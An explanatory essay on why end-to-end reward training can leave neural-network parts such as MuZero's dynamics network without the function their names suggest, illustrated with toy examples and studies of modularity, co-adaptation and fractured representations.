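# Why training a neural network end to end on reward can leave its components without an interpretable function

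## What it means for a part of a network to have a function

Designers of neural networks often name each part after a job, such as encoder, planner or world model. Many then train the whole network end to end, which means adjusting all the parts together to improve one measure of the system's output, such as the reward it collects in a game. Training changes each part only according to its effect on that measure, so a part can end up doing something other than the job it was named for, or something nobody can identify.

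The clearest case is a world model, which is, loosely, an internal stand-in for the environment on which a system can try out actions before taking them. A game-playing system may choose moves by searching the predictions of a part that its designers call a model, and play very well, even though that part does not model the game. MuZero, a DeepMind program for board games and Atari video games, plans with a part that may not model the real game. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020) wrote that networks whose architecture imitates a planning algorithm can learn good behaviour end to end, but are "not forced to learn good representations" and so may never build a proper model of their environment.

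Good performance does not show that a part of a network has a particular function. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect driving directions between points in Manhattan. When researchers from Harvard and MIT blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A system with a consistent internal street map could have routed around the blocked streets.

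### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. An input such as a picture enters as a list of numbers, passes through successive layers of arithmetic, and comes out as another list of numbers. During training, a loss function compares the output with some target and returns a single number, the loss, which is small when the output is good. The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training procedure then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

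new θ = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, ∇L(θ) is the gradient, and η is the step size. Training repeats this update on new examples, often millions of times.

A component, or module, is a part of the network that the designers have marked off and named. The update formula has no term for components, so this boundary makes no difference to the update. The designers can make the boundary matter by giving a component a local target, which is a correct answer for that component's own output, such as the true next frame of the game. Without local targets, the component is shaped only by the global signal, which is the loss or reward from the whole system's output.

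### A game with five squares

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, without anyone showing it the correct action. For example, a game might have a board of five squares in a row, with a counter on one of them. Each turn, the player moves the counter left or right (a move left from square 1 leaves it where it is). The move that brings the counter to square 5 earns 1 point and ends the game, and all other moves earn 0. A lamp above the board switches between red and green every turn but has no effect on the game.

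The state is the full situation: the counter's square and the colour of the lamp. The actions are left and right, and the points are the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy here is to go right every time. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return a player can expect from that state under a given policy. If γ is 0.9 and the player always goes right, square 4 has a value of 1, square 3 has a value of 0.9, square 2 has 0.81 and square 1 has 0.729.

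Now suppose that a network learns this game from pictures of the board. Its encoder turns a picture into a latent state, a vector of numbers that represents the situation inside the network. Its dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this component the core of a world model. A prediction network predicts a reward and a value from the next latent state, and a policy network suggests a move. To plan, the system runs both moves through the dynamics network, adds the predicted reward to the discounted predicted value for each, and chooses the move with the larger total. If the totals are equal, it follows the policy network. Bigger systems look further ahead by unrolling, which means applying the dynamics network repeatedly to its own output, and they compare many sequences of actions in a tree search.

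### Named job, training target and causal role

The function of the dynamics network in this system can mean three things. The first is its named job, which is to return the state that follows an action. The second is its training target, the quantity that the loss compares with a correct answer. Under end-to-end training, that may be only the reward and value at the system's output. The third is its causal role, which is what it does inside the trained system. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, a description of this role can give the cause of a component's activation or what happens afterwards, and preferably gives both.

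These can differ even in the five-square game. Suppose the latent state is a single number, the counter's distance from square 5, so the encoder turns squares 1 to 4 into 4, 3, 2 and 1. A proper dynamics network would subtract 1 for a move right and add 1 for a move left (except at the left edge). But if all the training games come from a player who always goes right, a dynamics network that just counts down, subtracting 1 whatever the action is, will predict every reward and every value in the training data perfectly.

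| Counter on | Move | Code of the square it really reaches | Output of the countdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | right | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | left | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | left | 3 | 1 |

The loss is zero, so the gradient is zero and training changes nothing. Since the countdown ignores the action, left and right always get the same total, and the policy network breaks the tie by going right, as it learned to do from the same games. The model therefore contributes nothing to the choice, even though an observer would see the system consult it before every move and win in the fewest possible moves. Only other training games would reveal the model's error. After a move left from square 3, the model leads to a predicted value of 1, but the correct value is 0.81.

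Philosophers of biology have argued over similar distinctions for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) contrasts two families of views. In the 1970s, Larry Wright held that a thing has a function if it is there because of what it does, and later writers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, tied this to natural selection. Robert Cummins instead defined a part's function as its current contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, as pistons contribute to a car's capacity to carry people. Training fits Wright's account fairly well, since the countdown's parameters are there because they predicted rewards and values. The analogy with natural selection is loose, however, because gradient descent adjusts a single network in small steps and does not select among a population. Under both views, the label a designer gave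 a part has no bearing on its function.

Cummins's account leaves no room for malfunction. On this account, a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its septum lacks the function of circulating it. Likewise, the countdown is a working countdown rather than a broken predictor of states. It fails only at the job its designers named, and that job is specified in their description of the system, not in its parameters.

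Critics argue that the causal-role account counts too many effects as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the examples of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve, and of the heart's thumping, which is useful to doctors but is not what hearts are for. Cummins replied that no objective line separates real functions from other effects, and that an effect's status depends on which capacity the researcher wants to explain. For networks, this is more a useful discipline than an objection, because a claim about a component's causal role is incomplete until it names the capacity. The countdown, for example, counts moves as part of the network's capacity to predict values but plays no role in its capacity to choose moves.

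### When a component counts as a world model

The idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small-scale models of reality and try out alternatives on them. We need a definition of the term before we can say that a component fails to be a world model, but the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found "no consensus" on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers mean a compressed representation that helps a system interpret its present situation, and others mean something that simulates future states. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its generated frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on the task. The performance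 test is no use here because it would count any component that improves play as a world model, whether or not it models the world.

A better test compares two routes to the same place. On one route, encode the current state and apply the dynamics network. On the other, let the environment itself move and encode the state that results. If the component models the environment, the two routes agree:

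g(h(s), a) = h(T(s, a))

In this equation, h is the encoder, g is the dynamics network, and T is the environment's rule for which state follows when a player takes action a in state s. Van der Pol and colleagues state this condition in a slightly more general form, which also allows the model to recode the actions, and add a second condition that predicted rewards must match real rewards. When both hold in a deterministic environment, the best policy in the model also gives the best policy in the real environment. *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (2021) defines its "forward model" by the same equation and trains that component directly to satisfy it, as a local target.

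The countdown passes this test on every move right and fails it on every move left. For example, a move left from square 3 takes the counter to square 2, whose code is 3, but the countdown returns 1.

The condition does not require a complete copy of the world. The encoder above drops the colour of the lamp, yet a dynamics network that adds and subtracts correctly still satisfies it for every state and action. This seems right, since a street map that leaves out the trees is still a map. But the equation alone does not rule out a useless model whose encoder turns every state into the same number and whose dynamics network always returns that number. The condition on rewards excludes this model, but it can be a weak safeguard in practice. In the five-square game, only one of the eight combinations of square and move earns a point. On a board of a hundred squares it would be one in 198, and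 a model that always predicted zero reward would almost never be wrong. Van der Pol and colleagues warn that trained encoders may collapse in this way when rewards are sparse.

Even if the two routes agree, a person might not be able to say what the latent state stands for. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) addresses this with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A person can describe the living room simply as the robot's position on a floor plan, while the robot's network receives only camera images. If some simple function, typically a linear one, recovers that position from the network's internal state, then the network contains a world model in their sense. The function has to be simple because a complicated one might compute the position itself, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. Li and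 colleagues deal only with states and leave actions to future work, so neither definition is enough alone. Together they define a world model as a component whose states correspond to states of the environment and change as the environment does. In real networks both conditions hold only approximately, so being a world model is a matter of degree.

They add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. If an equally simple function could read the same information straight from the input, the network has not learned it. This would apply to the five-square game if the picture had one pixel per square, because the counter's position could be read from the picture before any training. Finding the information is also unsurprising if the output already contains it, as when someone finds sentiment inside a network trained to report the sentiment of a text. Finally, the network must use the information.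 A latent state that holds the counter's position fails this condition if no later part of the network reads the numbers that hold it.

Li and colleagues look only at the inside of the network to decide whether it has a model, while others prefer to judge by behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. People usually ask whether a network has a model to learn whether its good performance will carry over to new situations, and Manhattan's blocked streets suggest that Li and colleagues are right to press this point. They are less convincing on reinforcement learning. They write that there is "no mystery involved" about where the model is when designers provide an explicit module for it, but they concede in a footnote that networks called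 "world models" need not contain one under the definition.

### Probes, decoders and interventions

Researchers use probes and decoders as two of their main tools for examining trained components. A probe is a small model trained to read a given quantity, such as the counter's square, from a latent state. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the state, but Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that this does not show that the network uses it. A decoder is a network that turns a latent state back into an observation, so that a person can look at what the dynamics network has predicted.

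In an intervention, researchers change a latent state or a component and record what the rest of the system does. Li and colleagues cite a network from 2017 that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews and had a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. The network generated negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. This is good evidence that the neuron affects the output. However, Hu and colleagues distinguish this causal relevance from a causal role, because several accounts of what a component does may fit the same effect.

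With the countdown, a careless user of either method would miss that the dynamics network ignores the move. If researchers trained and tested a probe only on games with moves to the right, it would read the counter's position perfectly from the network's output. If they lowered the output for a left move by 1, the system would go left, which would show that the planner depends on the network.

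## How one overall training signal shapes the parts

Training left the countdown in the five-square game unchanged because its loss was already zero. When the loss is above zero, every component changes, and the chain rule of calculus gives the direction and size of each change.

### The gradient that a component receives

Take a system of two components. The first, with parameters φ, turns an input x into an intermediate result z. The second, with parameters ψ, turns z into the output y. The loss L compares y with a target. The gradients for the two components are:

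∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂z) · (∂z/∂φ)

∂L/∂ψ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂ψ)

Both gradients start with ∂L/∂y, the effect of the output on the loss. In the first line, ∂z/∂φ is the effect of the first component's parameters on its own result. The factor between them, ∂y/∂z, measures how strongly the second component currently reacts to its input. The first component's correction therefore depends on the current state of the second component, including any faults. The second component's correction also depends on the first, because the value of ∂y/∂ψ depends on the z that the first component supplies. In a longer chain, the middle factor becomes a product of sensitivities, one for each later component.

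Neither the update formula nor the two gradients depend on the components' names, so swapping the labels "encoder" and "planner" would leave both gradients unchanged. Without a local target, z affects the loss only through y.

The first component can therefore pass its result to the second in many different forms. For example, the first could scramble its result in some reversible way, and the second could unscramble it before doing anything else. The output would be the same, so the loss would be too. If both components are flexible enough to do this, the global signal does not favour the readable version of z over the scrambled one.

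### When the signal is a single return

In reinforcement learning, the global signal may be a single return. Policy-gradient methods train on it by making an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, applies this update for each move:

new θ = θ + η · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gives action a in state s, and G is the return from that action on. The sign is plus because the aim is to increase the return rather than reduce a loss. θ includes the parameters of every component, so the same G scales all their updates.

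For example, suppose that the encoder in the five-square game gives squares 2 and 3 the same code, and that a policy network chooses moves from the code alone. The counter starts on square 2, the system goes right three times, and it wins. With γ at 0.9, the return from the first move is 0.81. The update multiplies the gradients for the encoder and the policy network by 0.81, and both change so that "right" becomes more likely on that picture. The update does not correct the encoder's confusion of the two squares, and further games would not either, since right is the best move from both.

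The components change in different ways because the chain rule still applies inside ∇ log π, but the return does not show which component caused a poor result. It does not even show which other move would have been better, whereas a supervised loss at least shows in which direction the output was wrong. Averaged over many games, returns distinguish good moves from bad ones, but they can distinguish a good encoder from a bad one only where the difference leads to different moves.

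### A doubler and a tripler

The smallest network with two parts has two numbers in it. Its output is w2·w1·x and the target is 6x. The designers label w1 "doubles" and w2 "triples", which would be true if w1 were 2 and w2 were 3. With x = 1, the loss is (6 − w1w2)², and the gradients are:

∂L/∂w1 = −2(6 − w1w2) · w2

∂L/∂w2 = −2(6 − w1w2) · w1

Each part's gradient contains the other part's weight. Suppose w1 starts at 3 and w2 at 1. The gradients are −6 and −18, so w2 initially grows three times as fast as w1. Multiplying each gradient by its own weight gives the same result, so w1² and w2² grow at the same rate if the steps are very small. Their difference, w1² − w2², therefore stays at its starting value of 9 − 1 = 8. Training stops when w1w2 reaches 6, and the only positive weights that meet both conditions are w1 ≈ 3.35 and w2 ≈ 1.79.

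The network now multiplies every input by exactly 6, and both labels are false. The first weight started 1 away from its label and ended 1.35 away, while the loss fell from 9 to 0. Other starting points lead to other endings:

| Start (w1, w2) | w1² − w2² | End (w1, w2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1 | 8 | 3.35, 1.79 |
| 2, 1 | 3 | 2.77, 2.16 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 2.45, 2.45 |
| 1, 2.45 | −5 | 2, 3 |

The labels are correct only in the last row, and only because the starting weights happened to have the right difference of squares. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved a general version of this rule in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. They showed that in deep networks with linear layers or some common kinds of nonlinear layers, infinitely small training steps don't change the difference between the squared sizes of different layers.

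The example shows two separate effects. First, many solutions are equivalent, because any pair of weights whose product is 6 has zero loss. Second, work can move between parts. The network has to multiply by 6 in total, but the loss does not determine how much of that each part does. In a larger system, an encoder could work out the best move by itself, and the "planner" after it would only have to pass the answer on.

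What w1 learns to do also depends on w2's value during training. If the designers freeze w2 at 3, w1 learns to multiply by 2, and if they freeze it at 1, w1 learns to multiply by 6. If both start at 0, both gradients are 0 and neither part learns. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) demonstrated similar failures in networks with several non-trivial modules. In the worst case, none of the modules learned when they trained together, although each could learn if the others were already trained and frozen. The paper describes the problems it used as somewhat contrived.

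Real training differs from this calculation because it takes steps of finite size and estimates the gradient from a few random examples at a time, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). This randomness can change how the parts divide the work without making their labels true. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied a two-layer linear network trained to copy its input, with random noise added to the correct answers. With one number per layer, any pair of weights whose product is 1 copies the input. Training without noise would stop at the first such pair it reached. SGD reached one quickly, then drifted slowly along the set of solutions until both weights were 1 or both were −1, where the random gradients are smallest on average. By the same calculation, adding noise to the answers for the target 6x would move the doubler and the tripler to about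 2.45 each (or −2.45 each), so SGD would make both labels false wherever training began.

SGD favours some solutions over others, but for reasons unrelated to anyone's description of the parts. When Arditi and colleagues used larger layers and made some outputs noisier than others, the first layer stretched its input by amounts that depended on the noise, and the last layer undid the stretching. Under their theory, the intermediate result can still be rotated in any direction. They also rewrote each layer's weight matrix as a product of two matrices, which does not change what the network can compute. Training then favoured a different solution, in which the weights shrank to zero and each layer passed its input along.

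### A thermometer trained through a faulty part

So far the components have been free to divide the work in any way. Errors elsewhere in a system can also stop a component from doing the job it is named for. Suppose a thermometer component feeds a second component that should pass the reading on unchanged but adds 3 degrees. The designers leave the second component fixed and train the thermometer so that the system's output matches the true temperature.

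The thermometer's reading is the true temperature plus an adjustable offset b, which starts at 0, so the thermometer is accurate at first. The system's error is b + 3, its loss is (b + 3)², and the gradient for b is 2(b + 3), or 6 at the start. Training lowers b until it reaches −3. When the room is at 20 degrees, the thermometer now reads 17 and the system outputs 20.

Here training made an accurate thermometer inaccurate, and no other change to the thermometer could have brought the loss to zero. The thermometer now compensates for the second component's error, which makes the parts hard to replace or repair one at a time. If an engineer swaps in an accurate thermometer, the system reports 23. If the engineer repairs the second component instead, the system reports 17. Compensation also occurs in practice. In QMDP-net, a planning network, an incorrect learned model can make up for the planner's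 shortcuts.

Training the faulty component as well does not solve the problem. If it adds an adjustable amount c, which starts at 3, the system's error is b + c and both offsets receive the same gradient. With equal step sizes, each falls by 1.5, even though the whole error came from the faulty component. The thermometer then reads 18.5 when the room is at 20, and the faulty component adds the missing 1.5.

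### Co-adapted layers in an image classifier

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found signs of this kind of dependence in practical networks in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They trained eight-layer networks to sort photographs into 500 classes, with about 645,000 examples for each network. They then froze the first few layers of a trained network, reset the remaining layers to random weights, and retrained them on the same photographs. If the frozen layers did self-contained jobs, the new upper layers should have been able to learn to use their output as well as the old ones had.

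Yosinski and colleagues copied the first layers of a trained network, froze them, and retrained the layers above. When they froze one or two layers, the retrained network was as accurate as the original, which classified 62.5% of test images correctly. Accuracy was lower when they froze three to six layers, and lowest at four and five. At six it had mostly recovered, presumably because few layers were left to relearn. The drop disappeared when the copied layers could keep learning with the new ones. The researchers concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had co-adapted, meaning that their features worked together in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone.

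The same problem appeared when they reused the frozen layers for a different set of 500 classes. For the third to fifth layers, breaking the co-adaptation reduced accuracy more than using features learned for a different task did.

This is good evidence that the layers depend on each other, but it does not show that the middle layers lacked a function. The frozen layers still supplied everything the original upper layers had needed, so performance fell because the new upper layers failed to relearn what the original ones had learned. The result is also based on a few networks per layer, because each took 9.5 days to train on a graphics processor. And the first layers did have a recognisable function, since in image networks they nearly always learn to detect edges and patches of colour, whatever the training task.

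### Separate modules that do not specialise

These layers had no separate jobs to begin with. A designer who wants separate jobs might divide the network into modules with few connections between them. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether this is enough. Their network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each received a picture of one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. This task is easy to divide because each module can recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

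They varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. A standard measure of structural separation for two equal modules like these is:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the modules have no connections between them. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a probe to read each digit from each module, removed one module at a time to see which digit became harder to recognise, and measured how much each module's activity depended on each digit.

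All three measures gave similar results. The modules specialised only weakly even above a Q of 0.4, which researchers normally consider very modular. At a Q of 0.4, about one in nine of the possible connections between the modules exists. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. An earlier version of the experiment, described in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 neurons and somewhat different measures. Two of its three measures began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules were left.

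In the later experiments, modules specialised more when they were small, when few connections joined them, and when each saw only its own digit. If both modules saw both digits, they specialised once they were too small to recognise two digits each. They specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same, because one digit then helped predict the other. This fits the gradient argument, since the loss depends only on the final answer and so does not penalise a module with spare capacity for processing the other digit too.

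In one version, each module produced its own answer, and the network used the one with the higher score. After training, one module often made nearly all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. Béna and Goodman point out that this could count as specialisation, though their measures did not detect it. Training had divided the task differently from the designers, who had divided it by digit.

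A module's function could change while the network processed one pair of pictures. When the pictures appeared at different times, both modules started by processing the first digit. Once the second digit appeared, each module specialised in its own digit. This specialisation later faded if many connections joined the modules. A single label for a module's function would therefore be right for at most part of each run.

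These small networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, on a task where the modules need to exchange very little information. Béna and Goodman accept that other learning methods might give different results, and that looking only at the two built-in modules could miss a specialised function spread across both. But they chose this task because it seemed ideal for specialisation, so the weak specialisation they found is evidence against the assumption that modules designed to be separate will have separate functions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise found that forcing a network's weights into clusters reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. But groups of neurons did come to respond to particular classes of input when they had to compete for inputs during training.

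### Two networks that draw the same skull

It is hard to establish whether a trained network's disorder was avoidable, because there is usually no tidy network with the same behaviour to compare it with. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found such a comparison in Picbreeder, a former website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that received a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the site produced mutated offspring from those images' networks. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

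Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered one without changing what it computed. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the skull, using gradient descent on every pixel of a 256 × 256 image for 100,000 steps. The two networks produce pictures that look identical. Because the inputs are only coordinates, each neuron's activity over all inputs can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how each network builds up the skull.

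In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has twelve layers of irregular patches, and its two halves become symmetric only at the output layer. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close one eye, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Networks for images of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side, while the trained version mixes up the stem, the body and the background.

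They call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". The network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, separately in several places (fractured), and things that should vary independently affect each other (entangled). In the opposite, a unified factored representation, each regularity appears once and independent features stay apart. The bred weights were a perfect solution in the same architecture, so the tidy solution was available, but gradient descent found another. As with the doubler and the tripler, the overall training signal left open how the parts would divide the work, although this case is larger and nobody had labelled the parts in advance.

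Individual neurons may be the wrong place to look, since a network might keep symmetry in a combination of neurons. Kumar and colleagues recomputed each layer's activity along its main directions of variation, and it looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still broke up. These tests mostly answer the objection, though they would not reveal structure that appears only after a nonlinear recoding.

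The disorder remained in networks whose neurons used only ReLU, a standard function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It therefore doesn't depend on the bred networks' unusual mixture of functions, including sines and bell curves, which might have made gradient descent behave oddly.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about what causes the disorder, because Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in several ways at once. People guided the search, the networks began small and grew, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull. According to Kumar and colleagues, Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used the same kind of evolution to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way, and the resulting networks had significantly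 more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target, rather than gradient descent, causes the disorder, although a larger network is only indirect evidence of a fractured one. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* describes a 2026 replication in which AI agents replaced the human visitors. A skull that the agents bred, also without a target, was less fractured than one trained by gradient descent but less cleanly organised than the human-bred one.

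It is also unclear how far findings from three small pictures apply to large models. A network that draws one skull never encounters another, and with many examples it might be more efficient to represent symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen. They report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials out of three but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They say that GPT-4 may have learned one general method of adding, or may just have been trained on enough examples to cover more cases with separate methods. This caution is reasonable, but it means that correct answers cannot count against their hypothesis for large models, and only evidence from inside the models could settle it.

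Even if the picture is right, the disorder may matter when the network is trained further. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the skull study, tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They built a network by hand to compute |x|, the distance of a number from zero, using one weight to set the slope on both sides. They compared it with networks that had learned the same function starting from random weights. They retrained both kinds repeatedly on positive numbers only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, and measured the error on negative numbers.

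The hand-built networks forgot much less about the negative side, because changing one side also changed the other. Picture-drawing networks from Picbreeder had a similar advantage over trained ones. But a slope too far from the original could break even the tidy network's symmetry. The tidy networks also came from hand design or selective breeding by people, which most training cannot rely on. However, when Lehman and Stanley trained fresh networks with an extra loss term that copied the tidy representations, those networks forgot less too, which suggests that the advantage comes from the internal organisation, regardless of how it was produced.

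## How MuZero's dynamics network is trained and what it may ignore

MuZero plans with a learned dynamics network that has no training target of its own. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, plays Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible moves, using a simulator of the rules to find the position after each move, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) replaced the simulator with a neural network. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games without being given their rules, and set new records for mean and median score across 57 Atari games.

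### Representation, dynamics and prediction

MuZero has three components (the small raised numbers count steps and are not powers):

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation network h encodes recent observations into the first latent state, s⁰. In Atari, these are the last 32 frames and their accompanying actions, and in Go they are the last eight board positions. The dynamics network g works as in the five-square game, but it also predicts the reward for the move. The prediction network f takes a latent state and returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each next move, and a value v.

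Before each move, MuZero encodes the current situation and builds a search tree from it. The tree grows through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current situation and keeps following the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average return that earlier simulations found after move a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the probability that f assigned to the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that state. The factor c stays close to 1.25. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high P, and relies more on Q as the counts grow.

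When a simulation reaches a move the search has not tried from that state, g computes the next latent state and the reward, and f computes a policy and a value for that next state. MuZero adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, and updates the averages for every move on the path. It runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Then it chooses a real move at random, with higher probability for the first moves that the search tried more often.

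MuZero's search uses the real game only at the root of the tree, where it rules out illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, a simulation can follow an illegal move or continue after the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on training to make this harmless. The network quickly learns to give little probability to moves that never occur in its training games, and it learns to keep predicting the same value after a game ends.

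### The joint loss

MuZero learns from its own past games. The training procedure picks a position from one of them, encodes it, and unrolls the dynamics network for K = 5 steps, using the moves that MuZero actually played. It then compares the predictions at each step with what happened in the game and what the search found there:

L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0 to K. The reward term ℓʳ compares the predicted reward with the real reward u. The value term ℓᵛ compares the predicted value with a target z, which for Atari is:

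zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

The target z is the sum of the next n = 10 real rewards, plus the search's estimate ν of the value after that (here the raised n is a power). In board games, z is the final result, which is −1, 0 or 1. The policy term ℓᵖ compares the predicted policy with π, the share of the search's simulations that began with each move. If 40 of 50 simulations began with a move left, the target probability for left is 0.8. The last part of the loss penalises large parameters.

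Of MuZero's training targets, only the rewards and final results come directly from the game. The policy targets, and part of the Atari value targets, come from searches that used the dynamics network. Board games have no rewards before the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues leave out the reward term, and the dynamics network for Go learns only from who won and which moves the search favoured.

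The gradient of this loss adjusts h, g and f together. For an intermediate latent state, the chain rule gives:

∂L/∂sᵏ = (effect through the predictions made from sᵏ) + (∂L/∂sᵏ⁺¹) · (∂sᵏ⁺¹/∂sᵏ)

MuZero's latent state at step k can affect the loss only through the policy and value predicted at that step, the reward predicted for the next move, and the rewards, values and policies predicted at later steps. If two latent states lead to the same predictions at step k and every later step, replacing one with the other leaves the loss unchanged.

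A local target for the dynamics network would need another term, such as:

‖sᵏ − h(o₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ)‖²

MuZero's loss does not compare the predicted latent state sᵏ with the encoding of what MuZero observed k moves later, although MuZero stores that observation with the rest of the game. Such a comparison would measure how far the two routes in the earlier test for a world model disagree. The loss also does not decode sᵏ and compare the result with the observation itself. Some later programs add loss terms of both kinds.

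Schrittwieser and colleagues deliberately left these terms out. They write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and that its only purpose is to predict policies, values and rewards. The idea came from the predictron, an earlier DeepMind system whose designers treated its model as one more hidden layer of a deep network.

The policy term may still force the latent state to carry a lot of information. In Go, it sets a target for each of 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) at each of the six steps. A network probably couldn't predict these targets well without representing much of the position. But the policy term encourages this only indirectly, and training doesn't push the latent state to distinguish two situations when the difference between them affects neither the value nor the choice of moves.

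### A red room and a blue room

Suppose a player stands in front of a door. Opening it earns nothing and always leads to a red room. The game also has a blue room elsewhere. Each room allows only one move, which earns 1 point and ends the game. The encoder gives the two rooms different codes, but after the door opens, the dynamics network returns the code for the blue room.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the predictions compare with the targets as follows:

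| Step | Real situation | Latent state in the model | Reward (real / predicted) | Value (target / predicted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | In front of the door | In front of the door | – | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| 1 | Red room | Blue room | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | Game over | Game over | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The model gets the room wrong every time, but all its predictions are correct, including the policy, since each room has only one move. The loss is zero apart from the penalty on large parameters, which doesn't depend on the room's colour. A planner using the model would still choose correctly, even though a decoder would show a blue room behind the door.

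An encoder that gave both rooms the same code could do equally well on this loss. A model with that encoder would pass the two-route test because it omits the colour rather than getting it wrong, just as the model of the five-square game could omit the lamp. A correct model, a model that omits the colour and a model that predicts the wrong colour can all reach the same loss.

### Value equivalence

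Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which performs one step of planning. It takes a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, and computes a new number for each state:

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

A is the action that the policy chooses in state s, S′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over any randomness in either. When v gives estimated values, applying the operator once improves them by looking one step ahead. Applying it repeatedly produces the true values of the policy from any starting function.

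A model has its own operator, T̃_π, which uses the model's rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if:

T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

In the example, the environment's operator gives 0.9 · v(red) for the state in front of the door, and the model's gives 0.9 · v(blue). These are equal whenever v assigns both rooms the same number, as the value function does. If V also contains a function that assigns 1 to the red room and 0 to the blue room, the environment's operator gives 0.9 for that function and the model's gives 0, so the model is no longer value equivalent.

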